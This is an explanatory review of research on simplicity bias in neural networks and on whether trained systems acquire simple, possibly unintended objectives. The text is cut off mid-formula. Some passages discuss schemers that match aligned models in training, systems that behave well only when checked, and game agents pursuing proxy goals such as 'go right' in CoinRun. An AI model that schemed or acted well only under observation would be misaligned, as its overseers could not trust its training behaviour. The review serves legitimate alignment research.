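Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled ten billion random networks, each with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The function a network computes can be written as a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, the ten billion networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple, as measured by how far a compression algorithm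 could shorten the list of answers. The curve that best fit the frequencies implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1% and that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because no feasible sample could contain the rarest functions.

This bias might explain why trained networks do well on new inputs, but some other property of the networks could be responsible. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They used networks of tanh units, in which a wider spread of random initial weights produces a chaotic regime with a weaker bias towards simple functions. They trained networks with initial spreads of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2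 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly.

When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network (spread 1) made far fewer errors on the test half. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the other network typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training half did no better than chance.

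The weakened network still had a very strong bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its random weights produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity receives about the same total probability, which is nearly what the team found at a spread of 1. If the probability instead fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would be 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely in total as functions of complexity 20, even though each simple function would be far more likely than each complex one.

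In the dispute about counting goals, too, a simple solution's advantage over each complex alternative has to outweigh the number of alternatives.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify small images, although the networks were too large for the full calculation. They caution that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases well beyond simplicity. Their results support claim (a), that trained networks compute simple functions. A function in these experiments is just a list of labels, so the results provide no direct evidence about claim (b), which concerns objectives.

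### Random sampling and gradient descent

The bound describes random weights, but developers train networks with gradient descent, usually stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the two through what they call an informal assumption, that stochastic gradient descent samples close to uniformly from the weight settings that make no training errors. According to a related claim, the volume hypothesis, the settings in this set that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't. If so, gradient descent finds settings that generalise well mainly because they fill most of the set.

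*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes conflicting results from tests of the hypothesis. Peleg and Hein drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit its training data, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with techniques from molecular dynamics, and found that in many of their tasks the typical network that fit the data generalised about as well as a carefully trained one, or better. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because drawing weights at random soon becomes impractical with more, while Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets.

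Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so that the number of possible settings was finite, though astronomically large. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and records the training and test accuracy at each step. The more often it has visited a combination of accuracies, the less likely it becomes to return there, until it visits all combinations about equally often. The size of the correction needed for each combination gives an estimate of how many settings produce it. The longest run took 645 hours.

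In handwritten digit recognition with 30 training images, the typical setting that fit them all got 28.5% of the test images right, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent (guessing would give 10%). With 300 training images the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, which covered three network designs, two sets of images and two versions of gradient descent. However, the gap widened between 300 and 600 images in four of the comparisons, and it never fell below five percentage points.

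Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's own bias matters most when data are scarce, while the bias of the network's design matters more as data accumulate. This seems to reconcile the earlier studies reasonably well, but the evidence comes from small networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 examples. With more data, the gap might close or level off. The experiment also doesn't show whether gradient descent does better because it finds simpler functions or for some other reason. An argument about training based only on volume therefore leaves something out, and we don't know which goals the missing factor would favour.

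### Trading fit against complexity

Solutions also differ in how well they fit the data, and a complex solution may fit slightly better than a simple one. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the two considerations combine in Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior distribution over all the settings and shifts probability towards those that predict the data well. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

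Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−nℓ_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where ℓ_n(w) is the average loss of the weights w on the examples and φ(w) is the prior. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use Watanabe's approximation for large n:

−log Z_n(U) ≈ nℓ_n(u) + λ(u) log n.

Here u is the best solution in the region, and λ(u) is its learning coefficient, which measures its complexity. The logarithms are natural. The posterior gives more probability to the region with the lower total.

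A network with a single weight w shows where the second term comes from. If the loss is w², the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, so the learning coefficient is ½. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, so more values of w do almost equally well. The integral then shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and the coefficient is ¼. A second weight that had no effect on the loss would add nothing to the coefficient. Roughly, a solution has a high coefficient if many of its weights must be set precisely.

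Suppose a simple solution has a coefficient of 10 and a complex one has a coefficient of 50, but the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the worse fit (0.01n) | Saving from simplicity (40 log n) | Solution favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simple |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | complex |

The posterior begins to favour the better-fitting solution when n/log n reaches 40/0.01 = 4,000, at about 42,600 examples. Before that point it can overwhelmingly favour the worse-fitting solution, with odds of about e^268 to 1 at 10,000 examples. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly n^40 to 1, so more data only strengthens the preference.

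Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment by supposing that the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one aligned. They imagine that developers describe the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and that fully aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the resulting data. A model could still learn a simpler rule that complies on most training inputs but ignores many exceptions and moral distinctions. Enough data would eventually favour the aligned solution, but developers might stop before then. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because compression also trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

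A schemer that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as an aligned model, so the case of equal losses is relevant to scheming. In that case, a coefficient lower by 1 multiplies a solution's odds by n, which is a million if there are a million examples. But the coefficient describes the whole solution, not just its goal, and the theory alone doesn't establish whether schemers or aligned models would have the lower coefficient.

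The formula also leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, which may matter in practice. One of them reflects the prior. If we treat a pre-trained model as the starting point for fine-tuning, the prior should give much more weight to solutions near it. In the case with 10,000 examples, an advantage of 270 from the prior would be enough to reverse the preference for the simple solution. A pre-trained model that already represents human concepts might give such an advantage to aligned solutions or to some competing ones.

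Simplicity can also favour the solution people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution that generalised, which developers would usually want, and then moved to one that memorised the training tasks. The solution that generalised had the lower estimated coefficient, meaning it was the simpler of the two.

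The experiment also bears on the difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. They apply their work to training through the hypothesis that, after a given number of steps, gradient descent favours solutions similar to those favoured by a posterior for some number of examples, and that this number grows as training continues. The transformers found their two solutions in an order that fits this hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, however. Choosing at random among the weights that fit the data is a basic form of Bayesian inference, and gradient descent did better than this in every comparison.

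### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If developers can't write down what people value, they might have a machine infer it from what people do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Many different preferences could explain the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation would fail.

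"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores actions by how much the person values them, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including any mistakes the person tends to make. An observer sees only the behaviour π, so any pair with p(R) = π is a possible explanation. Every reward function is part of some possible explanation, because one planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

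Suppose that a woman can either save a bonus or spend it, and that she spends it. The intended explanation, let us say, is that she would rather have saved it but gave in to temptation. At least four other explanations predict the same action:

| Explanation | Reward for saving | Reward for spending | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0 | gives in to temptation |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | spends, whatever the rewards are |
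| Greedy | 0 | 1 | picks the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | picks the lower reward |
| Intended, negated | −1 | 0 | reverses the signs of the rewards, then gives in to temptation |

An assistant that tried to maximise her reward would help her save under the intended explanation and help her spend under the greedy one. Under the indifferent explanation, it would have no reason to do anything. The anti-greedy explanation leads to good advice in this case, but an assistant that applied it to the rest of her life would try to reverse all her choices, including the sensible ones. More observation wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of how the person acts in every situation.

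The preference for simplicity doesn't help much either. A short program can take any pair that explains the behaviour, including the simplest, apply its planner to its reward function to obtain π, and then construct the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair from π. Each of these degenerate pairs is therefore at most a constant c bits more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the intended pair and its negation differ in complexity by at most c bits. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which c is small.

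The preceding result is proved, but Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. The intended pair has to specify the extent of each human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both between cultures and within them, so behaviour alone may not determine the right explanation. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, without success.

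In a published reply, a critic argued that Occam's razor might be sufficient. The intended pair could be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. People do have desires and make plans, however imperfectly, so the shortest program for π might work by running the intended planner on the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, so a search for the shortest explanation would find the intended pair first. The critic added that one could construct similar degenerate explanations in physics by rearranging the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

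A co-author of the paper replied that the comparison with physics fails. Physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting what a person will do, and simplicity may well be enough for that. Dividing the behaviour into preferences and mistakes is a further step. The intended pair contains a great deal of information about which actions are mistakes, so it must be more complex than the behaviour alone unless there is a simple way to derive this information from the behaviour. The critic objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since if the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the information about mistakes adds no complexity.

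The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproven. But simplicity still cannot reliably distinguish a reward function from its negation, because a difference of a few bits in complexity may depend on the programming language rather than on what the person wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong's more modest conclusion still holds after the reply. People routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree, so if simplicity is insufficient, they must share further assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. The author who answered the critic accepted that dividing behaviour into preferences and mistakes is simple for someone who already has a human understanding of other minds. In other words, the division has low conditional complexity given that understanding. A language model may acquire much of it from human writing, which the theorem's observer does not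 have. The theorem also concerns a learner that compares explanations by Kolmogorov complexity, not a network trained by gradient descent on people's ratings. Still, a rating or a stated preference is itself behaviour, and developers make an assumption when they treat it as a guide to what someone values.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine when it is harmful to optimise a score that includes most of what people value but leaves something out. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each of them. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also increases with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum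 value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. The proof is simple. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Whether people end up worse off depends on how much they lose in the omitted attributes for what they gain in the proxy. Suppose a robot divides 100 hours of work between two attributes, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it. People's utility is the sum of the two values, but the proxy includes only the first. If the robot starts with 10 hours on the first attribute and 90 on the second, utility is 6.80. Moving hours to the first attribute raises utility until it peaks at 7.82 with an even split. Utility then falls to 6.80 at 90 and 10, 4.60 at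 99 and 1, and almost exactly zero at 99.99 and 0.01. Over that last step, the proxy rises by about 0.01 while utility falls by 4.6. If nothing sets a minimum for the second attribute, utility can fall without limit.

If the value of each attribute were instead the number of hours, every transfer would add as much as it takes away, and total utility would stay at 100 whatever the robot did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this contrast. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind to push utility below any level we choose, provided that the minimum values of the omitted attributes are low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The logarithmic case meets this condition because no attribute can fall very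 far without total utility falling below u. The linear case would fail it if hours could go negative, because an enormous gain in one attribute could then make up for an enormous loss in the other.

They illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score includes only the first two. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. In their calculation, the same happens whichever two attributes the score includes.

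This result does not depend on the proxy being simple. A proxy that includes 999 of 1,000 valued attributes can be very complex, but the theorem still applies to the omitted one if it competes for resources with something the score rewards. Evidence that training produces complex objectives would therefore not be reassuring if those objectives still left out things that people value.

The assumptions limit how far the result extends to real systems. The robot pursues the proxy exactly and eventually maximises it, whereas a trained system may have learned a different objective and may stop well short of the maximum. All the attributes compete in the model, but in practice some support each other. For example, a recommendation system might lose advertising revenue if its users became miserable enough to leave, so pursuing revenue would protect their well-being up to a point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell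 also show that people can do better if they revise the proxy at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world, or if the reward accounts for the whole state, for example by penalising large side effects.

### How far to optimise a proxy

In the 100-hour example, a robot that stopped at the even split would have benefited people. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance where such a stopping point lies. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

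Maier and colleagues begin by rejecting the assumption that training produces a system that satisfies its training objective. A finite network can't represent every function, the training data are only a sample of what the system will encounter, and the algorithm stops before it reaches the best possible solution. The training objective also only approximates what the developers want. Because of these shortfalls, real systems may not optimise as completely as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, but Maier and colleagues treat the shortfalls as further sources of error between the score and the goal.

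A system's score M equals G, which measures how well the system does what people want, plus an error ξ. Strong optimisation selects systems with extremely high M, which may be high because G is high or because ξ is. Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, in which the outcome depends on how often G and ξ take extreme values (the tails of their distributions). If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, optimising the score remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. It is harmful in the example with 100 hours. The error there is minus the value of the omitted attribute, so people lose the most in the states with the largest errors.

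To find the breaking point beforehand, developers would need to know how the error behaves in extreme cases. That would require a formula for G, and if they had one they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues think the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score doesn't constrain. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

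The argument that the breaking point can't be calculated in advance is convincing, but the claim that harm is the default is less secure, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and nobody knows whether the errors of real AI systems belong to the harmful ones. The theorems also treat optimisation as selecting the highest-scoring systems from a distribution, while gradient descent follows a path and may never reach the extremes. Developers can sometimes notice trouble by having people check the results during training, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the proxy. This works only while people can judge whether the results are good, and it would fail if a system behaved well only when people were checking.

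## Experiments on which patterns networks learn first

The mathematical results describe random weights, ideal learners and ideal optimisers. To find out what gradient descent does in practice, researchers train networks on data in which several patterns, called features, predict the right answer, then test which features the networks use. A shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the right answer in training but not in general. For example, a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds can do well in training by checking for water in the background, but it will misclassify a duck on a lawn.

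### Simple features come first and sometimes stay alone

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for at each stage of training. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it is below. Their measure is

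μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where Y is the right answer, F is the network's answer and L is the linear classifier's answer. The first term is how much the network's answer reveals about the right one. The second is how much it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. If the second term is zero, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

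One of their tasks used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had to separate the first five classes from the last five. By the time it performed as well as a linear classifier could, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of its performance. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for only 31%, so the network was learning something close to a linear function, not just any moderately accurate function. It later learned more complicated patterns but kept the linear one, even when training continued until it fit every training example.

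Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, that a network that learns simple patterns first may not go on to use all the patterns available. In one of their datasets, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine its class. A single cut on the first number separated the two classes, but on each of the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that the best boundary needs, so the first number was the simplest feature.

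To see which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers among the test examples, which removed any information those numbers carried about the answer. The networks were reduced to guessing when the simple number was shuffled, but shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. Networks learn patterns of five bands quickly in practice, so they could have learned to use the other 49. Using all 50 numbers would have made the networks harder to fool with small changes to the input.

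Shah and colleagues found the same with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, repeated this test with a small vision transformer, which got 99.85% of the test images right. Its accuracy fell to 48.05% when they randomised the digits (guessing would give 50%), but stayed at 99.85% when they randomised the photographs.

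The networks studied by Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, did move on to more complicated patterns. One difference is that a linear classifier made many mistakes on their photographs, so the training objective rewarded further learning, whereas the simple feature in the digit task already gave a nearly perfect score. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that a linear boundary could get at most 95% of the examples right, while each of the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature, so their simplicity bias reduced accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data.

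It is unclear how common such extreme behaviour is outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The datasets in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* also contained a simple feature that predicted the label for every example, or nearly every one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple features were predictive only for certain subgroups, and the networks did not entirely ignore the complex features. That setup seems closer to ordinary data, where a simple pattern rarely predicts every label.

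### When more data changes the feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat training as if it were a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the right answers to someone who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the answers, and then whatever extra information is needed to recover them exactly. The total cost in bits is

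J(p, D) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the description of the model p, and the sum runs over every image x and answer y in the dataset D. The sender pays the first cost once, but the second grows with the number of examples. If a complex model takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a simple one and saves half a bit per example, it becomes the cheaper choice after 4,000 examples. The trade-off resembles the one in singular learning theory, except that the penalty for complexity is fixed instead of growing with the logarithm of the number of examples.

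To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image had up to three useful features. The shape of the digit was the one they wanted the network to use. The digit was also red or green, and the images came from two groups in which the colours had opposite meanings. In some experiments, a column of pixels at the edge of the image contained a watermark that revealed the group. A network that had memorised the watermarks could therefore work out what the colour meant. The way they generated the images determines how often each feature could give the right label:

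| Experiment | Colour alone | Digit shape | Colour and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 100% | (no watermark) |
| Second | 50% | 85% | 100% |

In the first experiment, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on more images relied on the digit. More data therefore helped, since the digit would remain a good guide if the colours changed. In the second experiment, Marty and colleagues randomly reversed 15% of the labels, so the digit could not give perfect accuracy. To do better, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then gave way to reliance on the watermarks. Beyond that point, more data raised accuracy on images like those in training, but it made the network depend on a feature that would fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

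The same preference for simplicity therefore favoured a different feature from the intended one in one experiment and the intended feature in the other. The training objective distinguished the digit from the watermark only by how well each predicted the labels. The watermark counted as a shortcut only because of what the researchers knew about the task. Once the network had enough data to learn the watermarks, the objective did not favour the digit.

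The theory also predicted when the switches would happen. When Marty and colleagues varied the noise in the features and the number of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Having more patterns to memorise delayed the switch to watermarks, as the theory implies. But the networks switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely at the switching point.

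This success depends on how they measured complexity. They trained networks of the same kind on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction error the networks made before learning it. By this measure, a feature is simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. If a network's design made watermarks easy to learn, watermarks would count as simple. The result is still informative, because learning speeds measured separately predict which feature a network will favour when several are available. However, the experiment can't show that networks favour features that are simple in some independent sense.

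The theory fits the result with digits and vehicles, because a complex feature that predicts no better than a simple one only makes the total description longer. It fits less well with the networks that kept using the noisy simple number, which under the theory should switch once they have enough data. Perhaps they had too little data, or perhaps gradient descent differs from ideal compression in that case. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks with two hidden layers, because each estimate of complexity required training many networks from scratch. They also suggest that pre-training would make complex features available with less data, since a pre-trained model already contains part of their description, but they did not test this.

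### Two architectures on the same task

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses features whose difficulty can be set exactly. Each feature is a string of d bits, about half of which matter. The answer depends on the parity of those bits, which is whether they contain an odd or even number of ones, and the network has to discover which bits matter. Parity is hard for gradient descent because it does not break down into simpler patterns that a network could learn one at a time. Longer strings make a feature harder to learn, and random errors in the answers make it less predictive.

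Paren compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned features of 16 bits. The networks had seen at most about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings, so many other rules would have fit the training data. Their inductive biases led them to the rule that Paren intended, so simplicity was an advantage in this case.

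With ten times as many examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the MLP could learn 22-bit features, but the transformer became worse. On 18-bit features with 80,000 examples, it got only 50.6% of its training data right. When Paren gave it more steps in proportion to the data, it learned the same feature perfectly. The extra data had slowed training without making the rule impossible to learn, so this harm differs from the one Marty and colleagues observed, where the networks did learn the watermarks.

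Transformers did better with noisy features, while MLPs did relatively better with long ones. On datasets where either of two features could be used, both architectures learned to use the better one when given at least 80,000 examples, which agrees with the compression theory.

A harder test combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the MLP and the transformer both struggled to use the perfect feature when it was 10 or more bits long, unless the weak features were only two bits long. Training on new examples at every step improved the MLP but often made the transformer worse.

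Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but cautions against treating the results as a direct comparison of the two architectures. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting. It also had a lower learning rate and used two forms of regularisation that the MLP lacked. The experiments show that two networks can learn different features from the same data, but not how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

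### When the simple feature is the right one

Zhang and colleagues tested whether making networks simpler would improve them. They first needed a measure that works for large networks. They blend one input gradually into another, record how the network's output changes along the way, and fit a polynomial to the result. A nearly straight path needs only low-degree terms, while a path with many turns needs high-degree ones. If c_k is the coefficient of the term of degree k, the effective degree is

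ED = Σ k|c_k|.

For example, coefficients of 0.5 on the first-degree term and 0.1 on the third-degree term give 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives a value for the whole network. Doubling a network's outputs roughly doubles this value without changing the function's shape, so Zhang and colleagues also define a normalised version.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings, a lower effective degree correlated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The correlation was stronger than for the other measures tested, including the size of the weights. Adding effective degree to the training objective as a penalty raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.80% to 90.82%. The penalty was also applied while fine-tuning versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. For one version, average accuracy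 on five collections of unusual or altered images rose from 53.69% to 55.29%.

The penalty did not help with the joined images of digits and vehicles. The penalised network's accuracy still fell to 47.95% when Zhang and colleagues randomised the digits. They describe this as a plausible failure case, in which the simple feature is easier to exploit but less desirable.

Whether simplicity helps therefore depends on which features the data contain. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes a method that suppresses simple features in a network's early layers so that later layers can learn complex ones. A simple feature is sometimes the best and least biased predictor, so the strength of the suppression is chosen by how well the network performs on new data. This works only if misleading features predict less well on the new data. If the new images contained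 the same watermarks as the training images, the network could still perform well by relying on them.

Like the results on random networks, these experiments all concern claim (a), that trained networks compute simple functions. A preference for simple features is not direct evidence about goals. Direct evidence has to come from systems whose behaviour lets us distinguish one goal from another.

### Optimisation or the designer's choices

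Researchers often describe simplicity bias as a property of gradient descent. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the order of learning they observed would not occur with every algorithm that improves accuracy. But their networks all had standard architectures, so the experiments can't separate the algorithm's effect from the architecture's.

According to Paren's summary, Damien Teney and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the bias towards simplicity depends on architectural components such as activation functions, which turn a unit's total input into its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. In 2025 they designed networks with specialised activation functions that were biased towards complexity instead. If changing the activation function can reverse the bias, optimisation pressure alone doesn't explain it.

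*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* extends this work to CLIP models. The researchers smoothed the activation functions of some models and changed the scale of the layer normalisation in others. They measured simplicity bias as the ratio of a model's response to gradual variation across an image to its response to fine detail. In one model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, hardly changed, so whether smoothing strengthens the bias depends on the measure.

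The best strength of simplicity bias differed between tasks. For the same model, smoothing raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of it from 90.74% to 92.05%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, this model did best with less smoothing, and a vision transformer did best with a weaker simplicity bias than it had originally. Smoothing also reduced the first model's accuracy from 41.21% to 26.59% under one standard attack, which makes small changes to images to cause errors. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' suggestion that extreme simplicity bias makes networks fragile. However, many of the other differences were only one or two percentage points, and smoothing may affect a network in ways unrelated to simplicity.

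Forecasting models provide another example. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied transformers that forecast how a series of measurements will continue. Designers often group successive measurements into patches before the transformer processes them. A version of the model Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 measurements failed to capture rapid oscillations that a version with patches of one partly captured. The study also found that models trained on losses that measure numerical distance tended to predict an average of the possible outcomes, while models trained to choose among discrete values did so much less.

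Chronos-Bolt's designers intended it to improve on an earlier model, Chronos, and checked their changes on standard benchmarks. Yu and colleagues report that Chronos was more accurate in later tests on chaotic systems, where rapid changes carry essential information. The designers had unintentionally created a bias towards smooth patterns. Yu and colleagues suggest that the data also contributed, as large patches favour slow variation partly because it is the dominant structure in many series.

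The evidence therefore suggests that the designer's choices largely determine which functions are easy for a network to learn, and that gradient descent can strengthen the resulting bias. This fits earlier findings that untrained networks already favour simple functions, that a wider spread of initial weights weakens this preference, and that gradient descent adds a bias of its own. Nobody has measured the two contributions separately in a large modern model. Teney's results are the most direct evidence that the bias can be reversed, but changing a network's bias does not by itself make it learn the intended feature. In Marty and colleagues' first experiment, a stronger simplicity bias would have kept the network relying on colour for longer, and in their second, a weaker one would have led it to use the watermarks sooner, so a designer would have to know which feature was the right one before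 deciding whether to strengthen or weaken the bias.

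## Experiments on which objectives trained systems acquire

Small agents trained to play video games provide the most direct test of claim (b), that trained systems acquire simple objectives, because researchers can put them in situations where different objectives lead to different actions. A less clear test is to fine-tune language models on bad behaviour in one narrow area and then question them about other areas.

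### The agent that ran past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

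An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up by accident fairly often. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had computed their own baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

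When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test.

"Go right" may have been the simpler goal, since it is short in English and an agent can pursue it without recognising coins. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies (goals that coincide with the intended one in training) that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because it uses simpler features, suits the network's inductive biases, or is denser, meaning that it more often gives the agent something to achieve. The researchers did not measure any of these properties, so the experiment doesn't establish which of them mattered.

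The agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made it possible for the agent to pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic rated the position just before the wall most highly. The actor had apparently learned "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". One reward had produced two different proxies in the same system, so it is not clear that training had selected a single simplest goal.

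Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half the keys. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. "Collect keys" is not obviously a shorter goal than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest that density was one reason for the result, which seems at least as plausible an explanation as simplicity.

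There is also a difficulty in saying what goal an agent has. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a sequence of actions τ. One treats the system as an agent with some reward function R, and averages over the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

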